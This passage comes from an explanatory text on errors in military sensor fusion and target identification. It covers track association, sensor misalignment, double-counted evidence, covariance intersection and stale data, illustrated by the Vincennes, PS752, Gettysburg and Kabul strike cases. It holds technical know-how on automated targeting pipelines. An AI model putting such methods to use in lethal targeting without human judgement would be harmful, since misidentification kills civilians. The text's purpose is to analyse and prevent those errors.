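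Now suppose the sensor loses the truck for 60 seconds. An uncertainty of 5 m per second in its speed produces a position error of 300 m over that time, which combines with the earlier 50 m error to give √(50² + 300²), or 304 m. The gate now covers 2.7 km² and contains about 107 other vehicles. It still has a 99% chance of containing the truck, but it barely narrows the search. Shrinking the gate would not help much, because it would exclude the truck more often.

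### Choosing among the reports

The last step is to choose among the reports inside the gate. The simplest method, nearest neighbour, takes the report with the smallest d². If the other vehicles are scattered at random with density ρ, and every vehicle including the truck produces a report, the probability that the nearest report comes from the truck is

1 / (1 + 2πρσ²)

At 40 vehicles per km², this gives a 99% probability of choosing the right vehicle when the position error σ is 5 m, which a drone with an uninterrupted view might achieve. The probability falls to 61% at 50 m and to 4% after the 60-second gap. If only one vehicle in 20 resembles the truck and the software ignores the rest, the probability after the gap rises to 46%.

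Before the gap, the software gave the truck a 94% probability of being a launcher. Afterwards, there is only a 4% chance that the track still follows the same truck. If launchers make up 0.5% of the traffic, as in the region with 50 launchers among 10,000 vehicles, the probability that the tracked vehicle is a launcher is now also about 4%, but software that carries the label across the gap would still display 94%.

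Nearest neighbour also fails if the truck produces no report, perhaps because it has stopped under a bridge. Even with the smaller gate, there is a 94% chance that at least one other vehicle is inside it, in which case the method will attach the closest vehicle's report to the truck's track.

The same reports can fit several tracks. Suppose track A has a d² of 1 to the first report and 2 to the second, while track B has 1.5 to the first and 8 to the second. A method that starts with the smallest distance gives the first report to A and leaves B with the second, for a total of 9. Swapping the reports lowers the total to 3.5. *Radar networks* (2020), a review of tracking with several radars, notes that starting with the smallest distance does not guarantee the best overall assignment. Global nearest neighbour finds the smallest total, usually with the Hungarian algorithm.

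The matches with the smallest total distance are not always the most probable. Suppose a report lies 100 m from the predicted position of one vehicle, whose error is 50 m, and 300 m from that of another, whose error is 304 m after a gap. The values of d² are 4.0 and 0.97, so the report is matched to the poorly tracked vehicle. But that vehicle's possible positions are spread over a much larger area, which makes a report at any particular spot less likely. When this is included, the well-tracked vehicle is about eight times as likely to have produced the report, if nothing else favours either vehicle. *A Complete Derivation Of The Association Log-Likelihood Distance For Multi-Object Tracking* (Altendorfer and Wirkert, 2015) derives a distance from such likelihoods, which on average produced better matches in simulations than the Mahalanobis distance.

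Global nearest neighbour still keeps only one answer. *Maneuvering, Multi-Target Tracking using Particle Filters* (2019) says that nearest-neighbour matching neglects "many other feasible hypotheses". Two other families of methods keep some of those hypotheses.

Joint probabilistic data association estimates the probability that each report in the gate belongs to the track, and the probability that the sensor missed the object. It checks these probabilities across all tracks so that no report counts in full toward more than one, then updates each track with a weighted average. *Radar networks* cites a comparison in which the single-target version of this method was more robust than nearest neighbour when there were false reports.

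The average can place the target where neither vehicle is. Suppose that one precise report, 60 m east of the truck's predicted position, has a 50% probability of coming from the truck, and another, 60 m west, has a 40% probability. The remaining 10% is the probability that the sensor missed the truck. The weighted average lies 6 m east of the prediction, far from both vehicles. The standard deviation of the estimate reflects the ambiguity by rising to nearly 60 m. But if the interface passes on only the coordinates, a missile could land on empty road or on a third vehicle between the two.

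Multiple-hypothesis tracking postpones the decision. It keeps several histories, each with its own set of tracks. In one, for example, the truck turned north at the junction, and in another it went straight on. Later reports may then show which history was right, whereas nearest neighbour cannot return to an alternative it has discarded. The number of histories grows quickly. With four candidate reports and the possibility of a missed detection, a single track has five options at each step, which produces 15,625 histories after six steps. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains that the software therefore keeps a small set of histories and prunes the less likely ones. If it prunes too early, it may delete the true history, and the remaining ones may not reveal the mistake.

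### Registration and clock errors

All these methods depend on the sensors using consistent values for north, their own positions and the time. If a radar's bearing is off by 1°, it shifts an object 30 km away sideways by 30,000 × tan 1°, or about 524 m. At 3 km, the same error shifts an object by only about 52 m, so a test on nearby objects may not reveal it.

The shift puts the truck's own radar report outside a gate with a radius of 152 m. The software may then start a second track for a truck that does not exist, or it may attach another vehicle's report from inside the gate to the truck's track. Engineers could widen the gate to 524 m to include the true report, but it would then contain about 35 other vehicles in the same town.

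As with the misaligned camera, averaging more reports does not remove the shift, so a hundred radar reports that agree to within 10 m are weak evidence that the radar is pointing the right way.

Clock errors are harder to notice because they affect only moving objects. If two sensors' clocks differ by half a second, the sensors will report the same position for a parked truck but positions 125 m apart for an aircraft flying at 250 m per second. The shift follows the direction of travel, so two cars passing each other on a road are shifted in opposite directions, and no single correction to the map can fix both.

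### USS Vincennes, 1988

Official inquiries into three air-defence accidents describe failures of matching or registration. Machine learning did not identify the targets in any of them, so the accidents illustrate how these failures happen but are not evidence about machine-learning detectors.

On July 3, 1988, during a gunfight with small Iranian boats, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed about 290 people. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) found that the airliner was climbing normally inside its assigned airway. It had taken off from Bandar Abbas, a shared civilian and military airport.

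The main mismatch involved identification friend or foe (IFF), in which a ship sends a radio query and an aircraft's transponder replies with a code. All aircraft can send Mode III codes, while Mode II codes are military. The airliner sent a Mode III code throughout the flight. The ship's identification supervisor selected the airliner's track as it left the airport and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. However, his IFF set accepted replies only from a limited area, called a gate, which stayed near the airport while the airliner flew towards the ship. A military aircraft on the ground there could have answered the query, because the weather that day let radio signals travel unusually far. The supervisor saw a Mode II code that the crew linked to Iranian F-14 fighters, and he reported the airliner as an F-14.

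The ship's main computer recorded only the civilian code for the airliner and showed it climbing throughout. A person made the wrong match by hand, using an instrument whose readings the computer did not always connect to a track. Crew members also reported that the aircraft was descending, though no data supported this. Fogarty concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's information.

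The system's design still played a part in the error. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted in his endorsement of Fogarty's report that the IFF gate did not follow a selected target, so the operator had to move it. Crowe wrote that the system had performed as designed, but he recommended more work on its displays.

Crowe did not consider the false code critical. Without it, he argued, the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and the captain would have had to treat it much the same way. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, wrote that the air-defence team was convinced from that moment that it faced an F-14. The two views are compatible because Crowe was judging the captain's duty and Crist was describing what the crew believed. But the captain listed the code among his reasons for firing, so it probably did more than confirm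 a decision he would have made anyway.

A change in the airliner's track number may have caused a second mismatch. The Vincennes first reported the aircraft to other ships as track 4474, and the number then changed to 4131. About five minutes after takeoff, a console operator called up 4474 and got a different contact, 110 nautical miles away and flying at 448 knots. Anyone who still remembered the airliner by its old number could have read another aircraft's data. The airliner was flying at about 380 knots, yet the ship's report after the shooting gave its speed as 445 knots, which is close to the other contact's speed but may be a coincidence.

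Fogarty found that no two aircraft had shared the number 4131 and concluded that the tracks had not crossed over on the data link. This doesn't rule out confusion over 4474, the number that did pass to another contact. Investigators could not recover what the captain and his two main advisers had called up on their consoles, so the recordings don't show whether the reused number misled them. According to its abstract on The Black Vault, a website for declassified documents, a later thesis supports the captain's argument, which included a problem with track numbers. The misplaced IFF query is an official finding, but the reused number remains a plausible but unproven explanation.

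### Flight PS752, 2020

On January 8, 2020, an air-defence unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guard fired two missiles at Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 shortly after it took off from Tehran. All 176 people on board died. Iran had attacked US forces in Iraq a few hours earlier and expected retaliation.

Iran's Civil Aviation Organization identified a registration error as the first in the chain of events. According to its final report of March 2021, the crew had moved the unit and failed to realign it with north, so its bearings were wrong by more than 100 degrees. An error of 100 degrees shifts the apparent position of an object 10 km away by about 15 km. The airliner therefore appeared to be approaching Tehran from the wrong direction, and the operator could not match it with a departure from the airport. According to the report, he then failed to reach his command centre and fired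 without the required permission.

The missiles could still hit their target because the unit's own radar both tracked the aircraft and steered the missiles. An error in the radar's north alignment shifts the measured positions of both by the same angle, so their positions relative to each other stay correct. A misaligned sensor is therefore especially dangerous when it directs its own weapon, because the error makes comparisons with flight plans and other radars unreliable but doesn't affect the aim.

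If Iran's account is right, the human errors were failing to realign the unit and deciding to fire, and the machine processed its data correctly from a wrong starting direction. But the account relies on information from the armed forces that shot down the aircraft, and outside investigators could not verify it. Canada's Transportation Safety Board objected that the report did not explain why the events it described happened. In June 2021, a Canadian government forensic team found no evidence that the shootdown was premeditated, but it criticised Iran for leaving major questions unanswered and held senior officials responsible for the conditions that led to the launch. A month earlier, in a civil case that Iran did not defend, an Ontario judge had ruled that the shootdown was probably intentional.

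Misalignment is also doubtful as a full explanation because it changes an object's apparent position and course, but not its speed, its height or whether it is climbing. An airliner climbing out of an airport does not move much like an incoming cruise missile, even on a display rotated by 100 degrees.

### USS Gettysburg, 2024

Early on December 22, 2024, local time, the US cruiser Gettysburg fired at two American F/A-18 Super Hornets that were returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed a jet after its two crew members had ejected, and the second narrowly missed the other jet. The ship had mistaken the first jet for an anti-ship cruise missile like those Yemen's Houthi forces were firing at the carrier group.

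TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the Navy's investigation on faults in the cruiser's identification friend or foe (IFF) system, which included outdated displays and IFF replies "not correlating with CEC". CEC is a network that combines radar measurements from several ships and aircraft into shared tracks, so a friendly reply was not matched to the aircraft that sent it. Link 16, the data link over which aircraft report their own positions, had also suffered repeated outages. A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem was not limited to cruisers, and the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the incident on correcting faults in the ships' Aegis combat system.

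A missing friendly reply is strong evidence of a missile only if the equipment works. Suppose a working system shows a reply from 98% of friendly jets and never from a missile. A missing reply then multiplies the odds that the object is a missile by 50. If faults hide 60% of the replies, the system shows one for only 39% of friendly jets, and a missing reply multiplies the odds by 1.6. A crew that doesn't know about the faults will therefore overestimate the strength of this evidence by a factor of about 30.

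According to TWZ, the crew members on duty did not know that the IFF system was failing. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that observers on the Gettysburg believed all friendly aircraft had already landed, and that the two jets were tagged as "unknown" instead of "friendly". Link 16 had gone down for about three hours that evening and come back more than two hours before the shooting. Investigators blamed an "expectation and false belief" that both systems were working, and distractions among the crew.

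Other sources of information were weak too. The Gettysburg had reduced its radar coverage while its helicopter landed, and a radar aircraft overhead had technical problems. The carrier air wing's defence plan had not reached every unit. The ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group. After the first report of the shooting, the group's battle watch captain gave no order to stop for almost five minutes.

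The investigation nevertheless judged the cruiser captain's decision wrong, given all the information available to him. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists only poor joint training, a lack of forceful backup on the ship and a lack of cohesion in the group. It leaves out the equipment faults that the investigation describes in detail. The public version of the investigation is heavily redacted, so it is unclear how much each fault contributed to the tags on the two jets. It does show that the equipment failed to identify the jets reliably, and that people who could have discovered this failure treated the missing identification as meaningful.

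### Phones, people and buildings

Intelligence analysts face the same matching problem when they connect phones, names, cars and addresses. A phone intercept locates a phone. To locate a person, an analyst needs further links, each of which can be wrong. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the phone belongs to the suspect, an 80% chance that he is carrying it if it is his, and a 70% chance that it is in the marked building rather than next door if he is carrying it. The probability that all three links are correct is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50%, but a map that labels the building with his name does not show this uncertainty.

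Location errors are particularly serious in cities. An intercept accurate to within 100 m could have come from anywhere in an area of about 3 hectares, which would contain nearly 80 buildings at a density of 25 per hectare. If the software attaches the intercept to the nearest known address, it repeats the nearest-neighbour error and favours buildings already in the database.

Shared movements can mislead in a similar way. Suppose a city has a million phones, and at any moment each has a 1 in 200 chance of being in the same district as a suspect's phone. If the phones move independently, about 25 of them will match the suspect's location at two separate times by chance, and a third comparison will usually eliminate them. But neighbours and colleagues don't move independently. A man who lives on the suspect's street and works in the same market may match him a hundred times even if they have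 never spoken.

A physical description can identify a target only if few objects fit it. Before the Kabul strike of August 2021, US forces were looking for a white Toyota Corolla, and they followed a car that matched that description. Thousands of other cars would also have matched, because white Corollas were among the most common cars in the city.

Merging two people's records can be worse than one bad match, because all later evidence about either person goes into the same file. In September 2010, a US air strike in the Afghan province of Takhar hit an election campaign convoy and killed ten people, including Zabet Amanullah, a former Taliban commander. US forces said they had killed a Taliban leader named Muhammad Amin, whom they had tracked by phone. Kate Clark of the Afghanistan Analysts Network investigated the strike in *The Takhar Attack* (2011) and concluded that US forces had confused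 two real men and treated one's name as the other's alias. Amin was still alive. The US military stood by its identification. People made this link, and there is no public evidence that fusion software suggested it. However, software that merges records automatically can make the same error much faster, and systems that mark people as targets, such as Lavender, also run this risk.

Reports can also wrongly link a building to someone who only visited it. An analyst might record that a suspect's phone spent two hours at a house. A second person summarises this as "house used by the suspect", and a third enters the house as his residence. Each version is shorter than the last and sounds more certain. Even if the first observation was correct, it showed only that a phone had been near the house, and the family living there may not have known the visitor. Discarding evidence after a set time can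 remove some old links, but it doesn't correct a link that was wrong from the start.

### Checks on a match

Engineers can estimate a sensor's bias by comparing its reports with an object's known position, such as that of a surveyed radio mast or an airliner that broadcasts its location. Without such a reference, they can compare two sensors' reports on the same objects. Suppose each sensor's random error has a standard deviation of 50 m. The difference between their reports on one object then has a standard deviation of 71 m, but averaging the differences over 100 objects reduces this to 7 m. Averaging doesn't reduce the shift between the sensors, so a shift of 524 m stands out clearly.

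However, the comparison shows only how far two sensors disagree, not which of them is wrong. It also requires correct matches to begin with, and a badly misaligned sensor makes these hard to find. Starting with isolated objects, such as a single ship far from others, is safer because their reports can't easily be confused. The software should then correct new reports before it draws any gates. *MOTLEE* follows this order, and transforms both the measurement and its uncertainty before applying its matching rule. A unit that has moved, as the one near Tehran reportedly had, should repeat the test before it is allowed to fire.

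Engineers usually deal with clock errors by taking the time from navigation satellites and stamping each report at the moment of measurement. A stamp added on arrival includes the network delay, which may vary from one report to the next. Engineers can also check the data for clock errors. If two sensors disagree by 5 m about the positions of objects moving at 10 m per second, and by 10 m for objects at 20 m per second, their clocks probably differ by half a second. Jamming can interfere with satellite time, so a system also needs a backup clock and a warning when it switches to that clock.

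Once the sensors agree, the main protection is to keep rival matches open. The software can use multiple-hypothesis tracking, or it can withdraw a track's identity after a gap and require a new identification. The acceptable gap depends on traffic density. To keep the nearest-neighbour match 95% reliable at 40 vehicles per km², the position error must stay below about 14 m. If the speed is uncertain by 5 m per second, the error reaches this limit in under three seconds, even when the starting position is known exactly. In a desert with one vehicle per 10 km², reaching the corresponding limit would take nearly a minute. A fixed rule such as "drop the identity after 30 seconds" would therefore be far too lenient in a town and stricter than necessary in the desert.

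The same principle can apply to phones and addresses. A database can store "this phone belongs to this man" as a separate claim with its own source, date and probability, instead of replacing the phone's number with his name. If the claim turns out to be wrong, an analyst can remove it and find every conclusion that relied on it. This takes more work than merging the records, but a merged record may be impossible to separate later.

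Operators also need to see the ambiguity. A track labelled "launcher, 94%" should show that the sensor lost the vehicle for a minute and could now be following any of 107 others instead. If two matches are about equally probable, the map should show both positions, and the software should not send the average of the two to a weapon. Too many such warnings would overwhelm a crew, so developers have to reserve them for cases where a different match would change the decision.

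The inquiry into the Vincennes led to similar proposals. Fogarty asked the Navy to look for a way to make the IFF gate follow the selected track and to consider showing altitude on the large displays, which could not show it in real time. Crowe wanted those displays to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Such a display could also show when a track number changes and whether an aircraft has failed to answer an IFF query or the IFF equipment is faulty. With that last feature, the Gettysburg's crew might have realized that the missing replies meant very little.

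## The same evidence counted twice

Even when the software attaches every report to the right object, it can assign far too much confidence to the result. This happens when it counts two reports as separate evidence although they come from the same observation, or from sources that tend to make the same mistakes.

### What a second report adds

In the region with 50 launchers among 10,000 vehicles, only about 18% of the detector's alarms were right. Odds give the same answer. Before any alarm, the odds that a vehicle is a launcher are 50 to 9,950, or 1 to 199. The detector flags 90% of launchers and 2% of other vehicles, so an alarm is 45 times as likely if the vehicle is a launcher. This factor is the alarm's likelihood ratio, and it multiplies the odds:

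1/199 × 45 ≈ 0.23, a probability of about 18%

Suppose a radar with the same detection and false alarm rates also flags the vehicle, and its errors are independent of the detector's. The odds then rise by another factor of 45:

1/199 × 45 × 45 ≈ 10.2, a probability of about 91%

Using both sensors helps by reducing false alarms. Together they flag about 40 of the 50 launchers, but only about 4 of the 9,950 other vehicles.

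Now suppose that the second report comes from an analyst who saw the detector's alarm and typed "launcher" into a message. The analyst would have sent the same message after a false alarm. Given the first alarm, the message is equally likely for a launcher and for any other vehicle, so its likelihood ratio is 1:

1/199 × 45 × 1 ≈ 0.23, still about 18%

Software that treats the message as independent would display 91%.

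Two sensors are independent in this sense if their errors are unrelated. Good sensors usually agree because they observe the same truck, and that agreement is harmless. The problem arises when a false alarm from one sensor makes a false alarm from the other more likely, for example because developers trained both detectors on the same mislabelled images or because a decoy fools both.

Many pairs of sources are partly dependent. Roheda and colleagues handle this by mixing two calculations, one for independent sensors and one for sensors as dependent as their individual rates allow. Developers use training data to estimate the weight of the second calculation, ρ, which lies between 0 and 1. If the same mixture describes the two sensors here, a ρ of 0.1 lowers the probability after two alarms from 91% to 64%, because it raises the number of shared false alarms from 4 to about 23. A ρ of 0.5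 lowers the probability to 30%. An estimate from training data also gives little information about how dependent the sensors would be when they encounter a decoy that was not in the data.

### Averages that look too precise

Position estimates have the same weakness. Suppose two stations each estimate the truck's east–west position with a variance of 100 m², which is a standard deviation of 10 m. If r is the correlation between their errors, the average of the two estimates has a variance of

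100 × (1 + r) / 2

If the stations' errors are independent, r is 0 and the variance halves to 50 m². If the stations share the same error, r is 1 and the variance stays at 100 m². Software that assumes independence will calculate 50 m² in both cases.

Data that circulate through a network make this worse. Suppose the stations' errors really are independent and the stations exchange estimates. Both now hold the average, with a correct standard deviation of 7.1 m. At the next exchange, each station receives that same average back, processes it as new evidence and halves the variance again. After five exchanges, the software calculates a standard deviation of 1.8 m, although the estimate hasn't changed since the first exchange and its true standard deviation is still 7.1 m.

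Because the track's calculated uncertainty is now too small, later readings correct it too little. A new, independent reading with a standard deviation of 10 m should get a third of the weight in the next update, but the software gives it about 3%.

Engineers call this "data incest" or "rumour propagation". *Dynamics of Information Diffusion and Social Sensing* (2014) labels as wrong the formula that multiplies received beliefs as if they were independent. *Decentralized Gaussian Mixture Fusion through Unified Quotient Approximations* (2019) points out that stations can also share information without exchanging reports if they use the same model of how objects move. If both stations' software predicts that the truck will keep a steady speed, both predictions will overshoot when the driver brakes.

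If the stations know what they share, they can subtract it. Suppose station A and station B both used one radar reading, and each added a drone reading of its own, with a variance of 100 m² for every reading. Each station's estimate then has a variance of 50 m². The correct combination counts the shared reading (C) once:

1/P = 1/P_A + 1/P_B − 1/P_C = 1/50 + 1/50 − 1/100

This gives a variance P of 33 m², the correct value for three independent readings. Without the subtraction, the software would calculate 25 m², as if there had been four readings.

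The subtraction isn't always possible. Suppose two outposts each send an estimate to the same two regional centres, and both centres send their combined estimates to a headquarters. The headquarters now has each outpost's information twice. It can remove the extra copies if the outposts also report to it directly. *Interactive Sensing in Social Networks* (2013) shows that exact removal is impossible in such a network if one of the direct links is missing. *Online Reputation and Polling Systems* (2015) finds the same limit in a larger network, where one estimate would otherwise count three times. Both works model people passing on opinions, but the same arithmetic applies to radar stations.

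### Covariance intersection

Often nobody knows how strongly two estimates are correlated. An engineer who doubts a stated variance can increase it to be safe, but no guess at a correlation is equally safe. According to *On the Equivalence of the General Covariance Union* (2010), the standard formulas that allow for correlation guarantee a safe result only if the correlation is known exactly.

Covariance intersection avoids the need to know it. For estimates x_A and x_B with covariance matrices P_A and P_B, which describe the uncertainty in every direction, the method computes

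P⁻¹ = ωP_A⁻¹ + (1 − ω)P_B⁻¹

x = P[ωP_A⁻¹x_A + (1 − ω)P_B⁻¹x_B]

The weight ω lies between 0 and 1. Software usually chooses the value that makes P smallest by some measure, such as the sum of its diagonal entries. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* also mentions the logarithm of its determinant as a measure.

*Collaborative Bearing Estimation Using Set Membership Methods* (2023) states that if neither input understates its own uncertainty, the result of covariance intersection doesn't either, whatever the correlation between the inputs. In the paper's illustration, each covariance matrix is an ellipse, and all the ellipses share one centre, wherever the estimates themselves lie. For any known correlation, the best possible fused ellipse lies inside the area where the two input ellipses overlap. Covariance intersection always produces an ellipse that encloses this whole area, so it also encloses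 the best fused ellipse for every possible correlation.

The guarantee also stops the runaway exchange between stations. If a station receives its own estimate back, P_A and P_B are equal, and the formula returns the same matrix no matter how often the estimate circulates.

Covariance intersection loses precision. In an example from *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026), two one-dimensional estimates each have a variance of 1. Ordinary fusion would give a combined variance of 0.5, while covariance intersection gives 1, so the second estimate adds nothing. *State Estimation* (2026) calls such results pessimistic because the method can't use any independent information in the sources.

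Covariance intersection still helps when sensors are precise in different directions. Suppose the drone locates the truck to within 10 m east–west and 40 m north–south, and the radar locates it to within 40 m east–west and 10 m north–south. Covariance intersection with ω = 0.5 gives 13.7 m in both directions. Assuming the sensors' errors are independent would give 9.7 m, which might be right but isn't guaranteed.

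Engineers can recover some precision with split covariance intersection, the subject of *Revisiting Split Covariance Intersection* (2025), if they know which part of each error is independent. Suppose each station's variance is 100 m², with half known to be independent and the other half possibly shared. The method then gives a combined variance of 75 m², compared with 50 m² if the errors were fully independent and 100 m² under ordinary covariance intersection.

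None of this protects against an input that is already overconfident. The guarantee holds only if inputs don't overstate their precision, and the misaligned camera's averaged readings looked far more precise than they were. Covariance intersection applies to positions and speeds, not to labels such as "launcher" or "tanker".

### Zadeh's counterexample

Some fusion systems combine labels with Dempster-Shafer theory, which lets a source leave part of its belief uncommitted. A sensor might put 0.6 on "launcher", 0.3 on "launcher or tanker" and 0.1 on "unknown". Dempster's rule multiplies the beliefs of two sources, discards every product whose labels contradict each other, and scales up the rest so that they add up to 1:

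m(A) = Σ m₁(B)m₂(C) / (1 − K)

The sum covers all pairs B and C whose overlap is exactly A, and K is the total of the discarded products. Like the odds calculation, the rule assumes independent sources.

Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy logic, showed that Dempster's rule for combining evidence can turn an unlikely answer into a certain one when sources conflict. In his example, one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and 1% sure of a brain tumour. Another is 99% sure of concussion and 1% sure of a tumour. The tumour is the only diagnosis that both allow, with a product of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The rule discards the other 0.9999 and scales 0.0001 up to 1, so the combined belief in a tumour is 100%. A targeting system could likewise become certain that an object is a crane when its camera data points to a launcher and its radar data to a tanker, if "crane" is the only label that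 both allow.

Defenders of the rule reply that this answer follows from the inputs. The first doctor gave concussion a belief of exactly zero, and the second gave meningitis zero. If both are completely reliable, a tumour is the only diagnosis left, and multiplying ordinary probabilities would give the same result. They blame the zeros and the assumption that neither doctor could be wrong. That is a fair defence of the mathematics, but an operator who sees "crane, 100%" on a screen still can't tell that nearly all the evidence conflicted.

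*A Target Classification Decision Aid* (Mansell, 1997) describes a prototype for submarine crews that reduces the problem by discounting uncertain sources. An operator rates each source as certain, probable or possible, and the software moves 0%, 20% or 40% of that source's belief to "unknown" before combining the sources. Discounting both sensors in the targeting example by 20% gives 44% launcher, 44% tanker, 11% unknown and about 1% crane.

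The prototype also includes a rule by Philippe Smets that assigns the conflict to "unknown" instead of scaling up what is left. In the example, "unknown" would receive 99.99%. Mansell suggests training users to read a high value for "unknown" as a sign that the sources disagree, the database lacks this type of target, or the target is disguising itself.

Another method, proportional conflict redistribution, divides each product of conflicting beliefs between the labels involved, in proportion to those beliefs. Here it would give launcher and tanker almost 50% each. Abo Neama and colleagues used it in a case study on which country was secretly mediating in a dispute. The belief in one country was 0.48 based on one group of documents and zero based on another. Multiplication alone would have eliminated that country, but redistribution left it with 0.235.

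Smets's rule makes the disagreement hardest to overlook, while the even split could also come from two sensors that were both unsure. Mansell acknowledges that discounting may make weak evidence inconclusive, and suggests that operators could then repeat the calculation without the discount. This is risky for a system that proposes strikes, because it removes the precaution when the evidence is weakest.

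### The Kabul strike, 2021

People can count evidence twice without fusion software. On August 29, 2021, a US drone strike in Kabul killed Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation, and nine members of his family, including seven children. The public findings attribute the error to how people interpreted and communicated information, not to software, so the strike is a human parallel to automated double counting.

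Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 US service members and at least 170 Afghans at Kabul airport. According to CENTCOM's *General Kenneth F. McKenzie Jr. Commander of U.S. Central Command* (2021), the transcript of a press briefing, commanders received more than 60 reports of imminent threats in the 36 hours before the strike, some of which conflicted. Islamic State planners were reportedly using a particular compound, and the reports repeatedly linked a white Toyota Corolla to the next attack. Up to six drones watched the compound. A white Corolla arrived at 8:52 a.m., and the strike team followed it for eight hours.

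The team used that cue to interpret much of what it saw next. Two men from the car collected a bag at the compound. The airport bomber had used a computer bag, and the resemblance "wasn't lost on people", the Air Force inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, told Air & Space Forces Magazine and other reporters. Shortly after 11, men unloaded bags and jugs at about the time new intelligence described an Islamic State cell leader dropping off supplies. In the afternoon the team saw men load what it thought were explosives. Ahmadi had been filling containers with water for his home, according to Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike*. When a man approached the parked car, the team thought he was a conspirator. The missile struck two minutes after the car pulled in.

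Said interviewed 29 people under oath, 22 of them directly involved, and reconstructed the events without relying on earlier reviews. His full report is classified. The public summary, the Air Force Inspector General's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), attributes the strike to execution errors, communication breakdowns and confirmation bias, the habit of reading new information as support for what one already believes. It found that the car posed no threat, though the people involved sincerely believed it did.

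Said thought that the intelligence was probably sound, but that the team had wrongly linked it to one house and one car. Software makes the same kind of association error when it matches a report to the wrong track. According to Stars and Stripes (2021), US forces never found the Corolla that the intelligence had described.

A hypothetical calculation shows how the team could count the cue more than once. Suppose the cue gives odds of 1 to 10, or about 9%, that the car belongs to attackers. The team then sees five ordinary events, such as a man handing over a bag, and because of the cue it treats each as twice as likely for an attacker as for anyone else. The odds rise by a factor of 32, to 3.2 to 1, or 76%. The team has now counted the threat reports six times, once in the starting odds and once in its reading of each event. If an aid worker's errands would produce the same five events just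 as often as an attack would, the events should not change the odds, and the probability stays at 9%.

After the missile hit, officials cited a large fireball as a secondary explosion, and therefore as further evidence of a bomb in the car. Central Command later could not rule out a small amount of explosives, but found that the most likely cause was gas from a propane tank behind the car.

Even the initial cue is disputed. General McKenzie said the compound was definitely associated with the Islamic State and that rockets were fired from there or nearby the next day. But Just Security cites New York Times reporting that the military still did not know where the building at the centre of the plot really was.

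Said called the team's conclusion wrong but not unreasonable, given what they knew. Just Security questions how anyone could treat a common car, a bag and containers of water as confirmation. Said's judgement relies partly on further links between the two Corollas that he could not disclose, so outsiders can't test it. But the visible events were weak evidence regardless of those links, because innocent people in Kabul did the same things every day.

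### Tracing reports and looking for contrary evidence

Fusion software can avoid much double counting if it counts original observations instead of reports. Each photograph, intercept or eyewitness account gets an identifier when somebody collects it, and every summary, translation or database entry that draws on it keeps that identifier. The software would then detect that the intelligence report on the truck's depot only repeated the depot's database entry, and it would not multiply the odds a second time.

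This is difficult in practice. *Decentralized Gaussian Mixture Fusion through Unified Quotient Approximations* describes exact methods that must track the origin of every piece of information through all earlier combinations. If one analyst retypes a report without its identifiers, the record of its origin is lost. An agency may also remove a report's origin to protect an informant. It could instead attach a random code, which would show that two reports have the same source without revealing who it is. Mansell's prototype relies on the operator to know whether two reports quote the same source. That may work for a sonar team, but it is much less plausible for a system with more than 150 data inputs.

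When the second report's origin is uncertain, software can discount it, for example by raising its likelihood ratio to a power w that ranges from 0 for a copy to 1 for an independent report. With w = 0.5, the second alarm in the launcher example multiplies the odds by √45, or 6.7, and the probability becomes 60% instead of 91%. The choice of w is partly a judgement, so the screen should show how much the result depends on it. If a strike recommendation passes at w = 1 but fails at w = 0.5, somebody needs to find out where the second report came from.

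Knowing where data came from doesn't reveal every dependence between sources. Two photographs taken by different satellites are separate observations, but the same decoy can fool both detectors. Developers therefore also need to test how often sources fail together. Among 10,000 vehicles that aren't launchers, two independent sensors with false alarm rates of 2% should both raise a false alarm about 4 times. If a test finds 50 shared false alarms and the sensors still jointly detect 81% of launchers, a vehicle flagged by both sensors in the region with 50 launchers has only about a 45% chance of being a launcher.

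The remaining check is to look for evidence that the target has been misidentified. A reviewer asks what else could explain the reports, and which new observation would distinguish between the explanations. More video of the truck driving west adds little, because launchers and tankers both drive west. A view of its rear might show a hose, which would be much more likely on a tanker. In Kabul, one of the car's stops was the aid organisation's office. According to Just Security, the strike team apparently didn't know this. A search for innocent explanations might have revealed it.

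Said recommended placing someone in the strike team to question its conclusions (red-teaming). *Watchdog finds no misconduct in mistaken Afghan airstrike* (Associated Press, 2021) quotes him as saying that this person might point out that the same activity could be hostile or "very benign". An unnamed defence official told the agency that Said believed better communication might have raised more doubts but might not have prevented the strike. Said also limited his recommendations to urgent, defensive strikes in cities. Just Security objects that the team's methods had developed over many years and that their failure raises questions about other drone strikes.

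A red team can also repeat the first team's error. If its members read the same threat reports before they watch the same video, their agreement adds little support for the first team's conclusion. One member could instead watch the video without reading the reports and write down only what it shows, such as "three men load containers into a car" rather than "three men load explosives". Analysts could then combine that description with the threat reports without counting the reports twice.

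## Stale feeds and outdated records

Even separate, accurate observations mislead if the object has since moved or changed. A moving truck's reported position is out of date within seconds, while a building may serve the same purpose for decades. Live feeds go stale over seconds to minutes and records of fixed sites over years, so they need different calculations and checks.

### Live feeds and decision age

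The age of information is the time since a sensor made the newest observation that has reached the fusion software. Suppose a radar observes the truck every P seconds and each report takes d seconds to arrive. When a report arrives, the age drops to d, because the observation is already d seconds old. It then grows to d + P by the time the next report arrives. The average age is d + P/2, or 6 s for a period of 10 s and a delay of 1 s. Halving the delay would lower this average by 0.5 s, while observing twice as often would lower it by 2.5 s.

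Adding sensors usually gives the software fresher data, since it can use whichever report is newest. *Decision Age*, a preprint by Monzon Baeza (2026), shows that the opposite happens when a rule requires several sources to agree, because the evidence is then as old as the oldest report the rule had to wait for. He calls the age of that report the decision age.

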